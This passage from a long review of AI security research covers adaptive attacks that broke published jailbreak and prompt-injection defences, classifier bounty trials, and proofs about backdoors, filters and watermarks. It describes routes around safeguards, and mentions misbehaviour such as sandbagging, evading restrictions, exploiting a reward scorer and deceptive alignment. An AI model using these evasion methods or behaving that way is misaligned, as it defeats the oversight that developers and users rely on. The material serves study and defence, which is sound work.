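Rando and colleagues consider this a loss for research. Researchers can compare defences against pixel changes of up to 8 in 255, but jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. Even the boundary between an attack and a trick is unclear, since a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Carlini, an author of both this paper and the 2019 guide, had earlier told researchers to constrain the attacker, but he and his co-authors now say that nobody has found a meaningful constraint for jailbreaks.

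They also report the opposing view, that researchers have finally turned to real security problems, which are naturally harder than the toy version. They propose that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Papers of the second kind would use a narrow, formal problem, much as image researchers did. For example, a study could limit the attacker to a short text of fixed length.

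A claim can be testable even when the attacker can write any text. The attacker of the email assistant can write anything, but he can only send email, and he succeeds only if the assistant sends the wrong message. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly. But they doubt that anyone can set a reasonable limit on the inputs, and without one, strong attacks are hard to find and defences are hard to compare. Jailbreaks are harder to evaluate because researchers also disagree about which outputs are harmful.

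Some recent work on prompt injection restricts where the attacker can insert text but not what the text can say. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* criticises an earlier study for letting the attacker change anything in the agent's surroundings, and limits the attacker to places an outsider could realistically reach. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) sorts threats to language models by who the adversary is. The adversary might be someone who posts text online in the hope that a developer will train on it, an engineer who slips bad examples into the training data, or a developer who builds an agent that secretly sends users' data back to the company. A defence against the first could be useless against the other two.

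### Threat models as accounts of catastrophe

In AI safety, "threat model" also means an account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. In one account, a company trains a model whose aims differ from those the company intended. The model hides a dangerous ability during testing (called sandbagging), evades the restrictions on its use after release, and eventually nobody can stop it. In another, a small group uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon.

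These accounts describe a route to harm and need not include a defence or a human adversary. To turn the account of the deceptive model into a security threat model, researchers would have to treat the model as the adversary and state its capabilities and the information it has, as some now do when they test AI agents.

AI companies use "threat model" in a similar way in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. They usually mean a pathway by which a model's abilities could lead to serious harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They call the analysis of these pathways risk modelling.

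The wider meaning lets companies prepare for harms that have not happened yet. Aviation engineers learned much of what they know from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible. A company can use a pathway to decide which abilities to test for and when to act. Under the scheme they recommend, a company might require its safeguards to block a stated share of attempts to get help with a certain laboratory procedure if a model can guide a novice through it. The pathway explains why that ability matters, but to check the safeguards, the company still needs a threat model in the security sense, with a defined attacker and a result that would count as failure.

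The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read seldom go that far. The median company scored 18%, where 100% meant meeting all 65 criteria, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies mostly listed familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most made almost no commitment to look for unknown ones. For loss of control, they tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and their scores involved judgement.

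The two meanings can also cause confusion in conversation. A security engineer who says that an attack is outside the threat model means that the designers did not promise to defend against it, while an AI safety researcher who says the same of a scenario may mean that he does not expect it to lead to catastrophe.

The vagueness may soon have legal consequences. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what would count as a violation.

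## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A threat model defines which attacks would refute a claim about a defence. Someone then has to search for those attacks, and the defence's developers often search badly. Over the past decade, researchers have published many defences that worked in the researchers' own tests but failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### Rare failures and the worst case

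Many people who test AI systems for safety worry more about accidents than about attackers. They still test against an adversary, because random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. A 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues uses the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would miss the failure with probability (1 − 1/10⁹)^1,000,000, or just over 99.9%. Testers would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the public sends the system a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day.

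An adversary watches how the system responds and chooses inputs that bring it closer to failing, so in a few thousand attempts they may find a failure that random testing would miss in a billion.

In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini argued that if someone who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance won't cause it either, because the adversary could have used any input that chance might produce. He gave the example of a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user. The argument holds only if the adversary searched well and could produce the kind of input that leads to the accident. For example, a tester who types questions into a chat window learns little about what the same model does after a week of unattended work on a company's files.

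The 2019 guide gives a formula for what the adversary is looking for, the worst-case loss:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is an ordinary input, y is its correct answer and f(x′) is the model's answer to an altered version of x. L is the loss, which is larger when the answer is more wrong. The maximum picks the most damaging alteration that the threat model permits, and E averages the result over ordinary inputs.

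If a model labels all four pictures in a test set correctly, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average loss is 0. If permitted alterations can make it mislabel three of them, its worst-case loss is 0.75. A weak attack might find a damaging alteration for only one picture, and the researchers would then report 0.25. No attack can overestimate the worst-case loss, so a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

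Researchers can estimate average loss well from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but they can almost never compute the maximum. If an attacker may shift each pixel of a 10,000-pixel picture by up to 8 levels of brightness, there are about 17 choices per pixel and so about 17^10,000 permitted pictures, a number with more than 12,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so testers run the best attack they have and use its result as an approximation of the maximum.

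Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a designer has to show that no attack works, but the only evidence available is that the attacks people tried have failed. They therefore ask designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defence once it is finished, starting by asking why existing attacks might fail against it. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences.

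### Image defences that failed

The gradient is an unusually good tool for attacking image classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues had already used it to evade malware detectors. Developers use it in training to adjust a model's weights so that its errors shrink. An attacker can use the same calculation to adjust the pixels so that the errors grow, which means that anyone who can train a model can attack it. Carlini told the alignment researchers that this had surprised him as a security specialist, since nobody can find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program by such a mechanical method.

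A defence can defeat a gradient-based attack without making the model any more robust. Suppose it rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while searching for them, then restore it to check the result. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has misled many designers into thinking their defences worked.

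In the slides for his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called basically perfect, while machine-learning researchers had spent a similar period publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He did see some progress, in that researchers who tried hard now knew how to evaluate a defence correctly, and some could prove that no change to a given picture within a stated limit would alter the model's answer.

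The most striking case, two years later, was SABRE, a defence that processed each picture before the classifier saw it. IEEE S&P, one of the leading computer security conferences, accepted the paper on it for 2024. Its designers reported that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of pictures in a standard test, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of their results were impossible. The designers had reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by half the full range of brightness. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

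Carlini broke SABRE four times in about a month, each time by changing one line of code:

- The designers' test had replaced a useful gradient with a worse estimate. With the replacement removed, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.
- The designers added a rounding step, with a faulty gradient that pointed away from the damaging pictures. Carlini corrected the gradient and the attack succeeded on every colour picture, though on a model he had trained himself.
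- They moved the rounding elsewhere, which made the gradient zero and the accuracy apparently 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding during the search and accuracy fell to 0%.
- They removed the rounding altogether. Running their own attack now raised the model's accuracy to 100%, so Carlini added a minus sign to make the attack step the other way. Accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than guessing among ten categories.

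SABRE's designers told Carlini that they had meant the defence to resist only the attacks in their paper, although they had written there that it was robust to adaptive attacks.

Carlini showed what was evidently the last of these breaks in his talk to alignment researchers in Vienna on 21 July 2024. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held the meeting just before a major machine-learning conference, and 129 people attended, according to its report, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Carlini ran the published code, in which the classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered pictures. He then changed one character of the attack, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was 5%. Researchers had by then written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples.

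Carlini himself raised the objection that one bad paper proves little about a field, and he answered it by graphing the accuracy of the best defences under a standard strong attack. Accuracy had risen steadily until 2020 and would have reached roughly 90% by 2024 if the trend had continued in a straight line, but it levelled off. He allowed that researchers might have chosen too hard a problem, since they assume an attacker who sees the whole model and can alter any pixel.

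Carlini expected alignment researchers to have an even harder time than image researchers. An image researcher knows when an attack has succeeded because the label is wrong, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text also comes in separate words, so an attacker cannot change it gradually as he can a pixel. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend, since it allows far fewer variations than an image. Carlini agreed that it might be, but said he could judge an image defence in two days and doubted anyone could do the same for a language model.

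### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections to see whether they would withstand attackers who adapt. The designers had mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

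The defences worked in four ways. Some added instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others trained the model on known attacks, or put a separate detector in front of it. Two relied on a secret, including MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced with a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same action, the instruction must have come from the document it was reading.

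All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, with a language model trained by trial and error, with an evolutionary search and with human volunteers. For each defence they chose the version they thought most likely to work. In the evolutionary search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries.

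They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a method of training models against jailbreaks, failed in every test. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. For eight set-ups they also ran the same prompt-injection tasks with a fixed attack, a standard template that comes with the benchmark:

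| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
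| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who tested only that attack on that model could have reported a perfect score for any defence, even though the search succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks. The search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini stayed between 47% and 81%, below the headline figure, and Nasr and colleagues only conjecture that a larger budget would have closed the gap. With either the Protect AI or PIGuard detector switched on, Gemini completed about 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

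In tests of the MELON defence, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on an open model, Llama 3.3. When the attacker had the paper and the code, the success rate was 95%, because the attack could then make the agent behave differently in the second run.

More than 500 people entered the human part of the study, a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 set-ups that the search had also tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each set-up and the search had a single run. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best had a 75% success rate, and two others did worse than the search.

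The contest figures also show that a defence can fail even when few attacks succeed. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions got past an undefended Gemini model and 0.4% got past the same model with MELON. MELON stopped most attacks but still failed, because somebody got through. A company that can suspend an account after a few suspicious attempts may reasonably care about the success rate, but if one success would be a disaster, it only matters whether any attack gets through.

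Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their test tasks, the attacker cannot change such a plan, so the attack must fail. These designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful, but they are an important exception because they do not rely on a model to recognise an attack. Nasr and colleagues also thought detectors were worth having against unskilled attackers.

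### Whether the field is making progress

In their 2026 position paper, Rando, Carlini and colleagues extend the warning Carlini gave in Vienna. They argue that the field made slow progress on a simple problem and has since moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may produce little.

As discussed earlier, the problem is hard to define when attackers may type anything. It is also harder to solve for text than for images, because gradient attacks on text are inefficient, close to random search, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders who cannot generate strong attacks automatically have to train on known ones instead. Designers of image defences could sometimes prove a guarantee for changes of limited size, but no comparable guarantee is available when the input has no limit.

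Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, which makes evaluations less reliable. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and attackers can fool a judge like any other model. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the two will miss the same attacks and the defence will score almost perfectly. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be testing a different system from the first.

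Machine unlearning used to mean removing the influence of one training example, and researchers could check the result against a model trained without it. Now it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while leaving ordinary biology intact. Nobody can say exactly which training texts that includes, and when a model no longer states a fact, the fact may still be stored in its weights.

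Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. They argue least against the one already described, that researchers have at last turned to real security problems. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a chatbot must never explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden question into innocent ones, so the rule is hard to define and harder to check.

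Some people think that layers of safeguards around a model will make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but complain that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Critics reply that average resistance has improved but the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack.

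This last reply is persuasive for models alone, and for defences like those that Nasr and colleagues broke. But if a defence succeeds only when no attack ever works, one that takes a skilled person a hundred hours to break is rated the same as one that takes a minute. Security engineers usually try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. By that standard, a defence can improve without being perfect, but researchers have to measure the attacker's effort to detect the improvement.

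### Classifier safeguards and bounty programmes

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of that kind. Its safeguard consists of classifiers, smaller models that read the chatbot's inputs and outputs and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and have a language model generate training examples from it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a single answer is of little use.

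Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws. About 183 took an active part. The attackers knew how the system was built, and each had to get it to answer the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A successful report earned up to $15,000. From usage logs and a survey, the researchers estimate that the attackers spent a total of about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

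None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and none answered more than five in full detail. The better reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained marks through their length. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until staff found that a fault in the surrounding software had let text through after the classifier raised an alarm.

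The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they tested it with automated attacks rather than another bounty programme.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty trials on usable versions. Attackers had learned to scatter a request through harmless text, or to get the model to answer in disguised terms that a classifier couldn't recognise from the answer alone. The newer classifiers check the answer together with the question. In the final version, a check that uses the chatbot's internal signals and needs very little compute runs on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a stronger classifier. The trials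 used eight questions, and an attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
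| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four complete breaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own account, and the one complete break of the second version took 100 hours. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

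There were too few complete breaks to rank the versions with much confidence. If the final version were no better than the first, attackers would find complete breaks at the same rate of four in 695,000 attempts. That works out to about 1.1 expected breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find none roughly a third of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but people refine their earlier ideas, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between trials, and the versions guarded different chatbots.

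The row for the third version needs a further correction. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of paid work, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Sharma and colleagues admit that payment may also have affected the first trial, because attackers earned their money for answers with half the detail and had little reason to look for anything worse.

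Still, these classifiers did much better than the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke within a few dozen queries. Differences between the tests explain part of the gap. The bounty hunters needed one strategy that worked on several questions in a narrow field, while the search attack could write a new text for each task. It also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an ordinary user would not. Anthropic's staff ran and reported the classifier trials, although UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI also attacked some versions. The evidence supports the limited claim that a company can make a universal jailbreak in one field take a skilled person tens of hours while refusing very few ordinary requests.

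### Which alignment claims attackers can test

Security researchers' methods carry over best to claims about what a model will do for or to a user. For example, attackers can test the claim that a chatbot will not give detailed help with a list of weapons questions, because they can type anything a user could, and a grader can compare the answers with those of an unguarded model. The claim that an agent will not send messages its user did not ask for is even easier to test, because testers can check the mail log. One successful attack refutes either claim, but failed attacks support it only to the extent that the attackers were skilled, motivated and well informed.

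Testers can also attack the supervision that many alignment methods depend on. In training, a developer often has one model score the outputs of another, and a scorer with exploitable errors may reward bad behaviour. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from FAR.AI, warns that the vulnerability of all current models poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Nasr and colleagues saw a scorer exploited in their own experiment, when the model they were training to attack a defence found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score without meaningfully breaking the defence. A developer who claims that a scorer is reliable can therefore hire people to try to fool it before using it. Whether training itself acts as an adversary against the scorer is disputed.

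An attacker can disprove the claim that a model lacks some knowledge by extracting that knowledge. If the attack fails, the model may still hold the knowledge, and another method may extract it.

In Vienna, Carlini advised researchers to choose problems that do not include the whole adversarial-example problem, because those who have to solve that first will lose. An alignment researcher who is worried about accidents can often follow this advice. For example, to test the claim that an agent will not falsify test results while it maintains a company's software, she can limit the adversary to realistic bugs, deadlines and instructions, let him combine them as he likes, and check the results against the files. The agent does not need to resist every string of characters that a malicious stranger could write. This claim is narrower than a claim of robustness to any input, but attackers can still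 try to refute it, and a defence might withstand them.

The hardest claims to test concern a model's aims. A developer may say, for example, that a model is honest with its users even when nobody could catch it lying. To disprove this, an adversary needs a case in which the model lies and someone else knows the truth, so he can only use questions whose answers people can check. He also needs a situation that the model cannot tell apart from real use, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

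## What cryptographers contributed: security definitions and impossibility proofs

Cryptographers try to prove that a system is secure against every adversary within stated limits, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet, whereas testers can report only that the attacks they tried failed. Cryptographers have recently applied this approach to machine learning, where several of their best-known results prove that certain kinds of defence cannot always work.

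### The security game and the 128-bit key

Cryptographers define secure encryption through a game. The adversary, who under Kerckhoffs's principle knows everything about the scheme except the key, chooses two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and returns the result, and the adversary guesses which message it was. A blind guess wins half the time. The scheme is secure if every adversary with limited computing time wins with probability at most

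1/2 + negl(λ)

The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the key in bits. Limited computing time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The margin negl(λ) is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other such fraction, so 1/2^λ is negligible and 1/λ² isn't. At λ = 128, 1/λ² is about one in 16,000, which an attacker can overcome by trying repeatedly, while 1/2^λ is about one in 3.4 × 10^38.

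Nobody has an unconditional proof of security for encryption with short, reusable keys. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could win the security game could also solve a problem that experts believe is intractable. The weakest common assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try all 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Adding one bit to the key doubles the work. These figures assume that trying keys is the best available attack, and they describe only the cipher. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, returned to his 2010 warning that cryptography is badly suited to the main problems of network security, such as viruses and the theft of credit card numbers.

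Nobody knows how to give a language model's safeguards a comparable margin. Contestants in Nasr and colleagues' challenge succeeded against MELON in 0.4% of attempts, and at that rate an average attacker would need about 250 tries. Breaking Anthropic's classifiers takes far more effort, but developers have no setting that reliably doubles the attacker's work, as an extra key bit does in cryptography.

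In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev that some prompt will always get through any fixed set of guardrails. Vassilev adapted the reasoning that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show the limits of formal mathematics. His proof provides no method for finding the prompt and does not establish how large a security margin is possible. Some key always opens 128-bit encryption too, but the encryption is secure because nobody can find that key. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that get through and updating their guardrails until an attack costs more than attackers can spend.

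### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature of a model that lets anyone with a secret key control its answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that hires a company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The company could plant a backdoor, then sell applicants advice on which trivial details to change to get approved, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Checking the model's accuracy on held-out applications would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because applications with the right changes would almost never appear there by chance.

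Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability with a game like the one used to define secure encryption. A detector receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and must classify it. The backdoor is undetectable if no detector with limited computing time does better than chance by more than a negligible margin.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proved that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and nobody can detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Someone who inspected the model's internals might notice something odd, but still could not find a single input on which it differs from the honest version. Studying inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help an outsider make new ones.

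They also proved a theorem about detectors who can see all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single layer between input and output. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

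These theorems rule out any efficient test that reliably detects every backdoor. They also make it hard to certify that a finished model has no adversarial examples, because a model with an adversarial example for every input can be indistinguishable from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

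They also described two possible defences. A client could require proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, including in the choice of random numbers, but this takes a lot of computation and only works if the client knows which procedure it wants. Alternatively, the client could add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This cancels a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, provided the client knows roughly how small they are. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, one of the four researchers, compared such methods to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not you know that your hands are dirty.

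Several researchers have since tried to extend the theorem about visible weights to larger networks. The detector in that theorem has to decide whether the weights came from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model's weights have no known distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the guarantee to modern architectures, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

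Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some deep networks. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The result applies when the first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, even a detector with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. With compression of 10,000 to one, that is about 1%.

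Bogdanov and colleagues also reported a weakness in the 2022 work. In the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no advantage in finding them.

The closest thing to a rebuttal is Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), which considers a weaker attacker who can only supply labelled training examples. From these examples, the model learns a rule for when to misbehave. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

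Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both succeeded, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult to get. Kaneko also leaves out trainers who choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. The 2022 theorems therefore still apply to a client who does not trust the company that trained its model.

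### Filters that are weaker than the model

Goldwasser later turned to alignment. She told Quanta Magazine that she did not know what "aligning with human values" meant, because human values seemed to be a moving target. Filters, which block dangerous prompts or answers, are easier to define. She and her co-authors studied them in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025).

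Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many machines working at once.

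The speed condition is realistic, since companies want filters to be cheap. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as powerful as the model, someone would have to align the filter too.

They proved a related theorem about filters that read the model's answers. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. Together, the theorems show that no method of external filtering is guaranteed to work for every model.

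According to Quanta Magazine, the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. That goes further than the main theorem, which proves only that an unfilterable model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a "contrived" way, but reply that weaknesses that look artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, in which the thief exploited a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. One example cannot show how often this happens, and theoretical weaknesses that never mattered attract little attention.

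Some practical evidence supports them. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, got harmful requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, though Fairoze told Quanta that they hadn't used any actual cryptography. Their success suggests that the gap in computing power between filter and model is a real weakness, but the filters they beat may have been easy to improve. The theorem also does not cover safeguards with access to the model's internals, and Anthropic's newest classifier system begins with a check that uses them.

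Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals and could monitor more dangerous systems. Bengio and his co-authors accept that such a monitor must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that the monitor will work on every possible model, but they don't establish how well it would work on a model that somebody actually trained.

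### Watermarks

A watermark for generated text is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to the output and can later detect, usually with a secret key. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, a group that included Boaz Barak, studied strong watermarks, which no attacker with limited computing time can remove without badly damaging the quality of the text. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

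- The attacker can judge the quality of an answer.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the developer used. He also doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student passing off a generated essay as their own, for example, needs only an unmarked one that would get the same grade.

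Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three published text watermarks. For one of them, the detector's score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average for each watermark was between −0.09 and −0.07, a slight preference for the originals. The two assumptions therefore seem realistic for ordinary prose. The researchers expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which would favour the attacker.

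The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which survive only specified changes. Zhang and colleagues consider these useful for keeping generated text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient. *DHMark* (2026) cites the SynthID-Text system as a demonstration that watermarking can work at very large scale.

Three members of the same group later helped find a limit for one family of watermarks, those that hide a string of symbols in the output. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that if the symbols are bits, no such watermark can reliably survive changes to more than half of them. An attacker who replaces every bit with a random one changes about half, and nothing of the original string remains. The proof needs no assumption about computing power. They also constructed codes that survive any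 smaller fraction of independent changes, so the limit is exact. In one image watermark, cropping and resizing flipped about half of the hidden bits and erased the mark without visible damage. Removing such a watermark from text usually takes much heavier editing.

Cryptographers have both built watermarks and proved limits on them. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the scheme's output from ordinary output. The scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, but its detector needs long stretches of unedited text.

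### What the proofs imply for alignment

The proofs about backdoors and watermarks apply most directly when someone has a motive to do what the theorem shows is possible, such as a dishonest trainer who wants to hide a backdoor or a student who wants to remove a watermark. Many alignment researchers worry about a different case, in which an honest company trains a model that turns out to have harmful aims. No one there is trying to build the worst possible model, so a proof that such a model could exist does not show that training would produce it.

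*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) combines theoretical limits with evidence of failures in current systems to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. It answers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough by arguing that even rare failures matter when systems operate at a large scale. That argument depends on how often failures happen and how serious they are. An impossibility proof doesn't show whether failures happen once a century or once a minute, so the rate has to be measured in experiments.

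Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) examined the connection between backdoors and alignment more closely in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They considered deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. Such a model resembles a backdoored one because it misbehaves only on inputs that are rare in training.

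Their game has four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger and agrees with the first on almost all other inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

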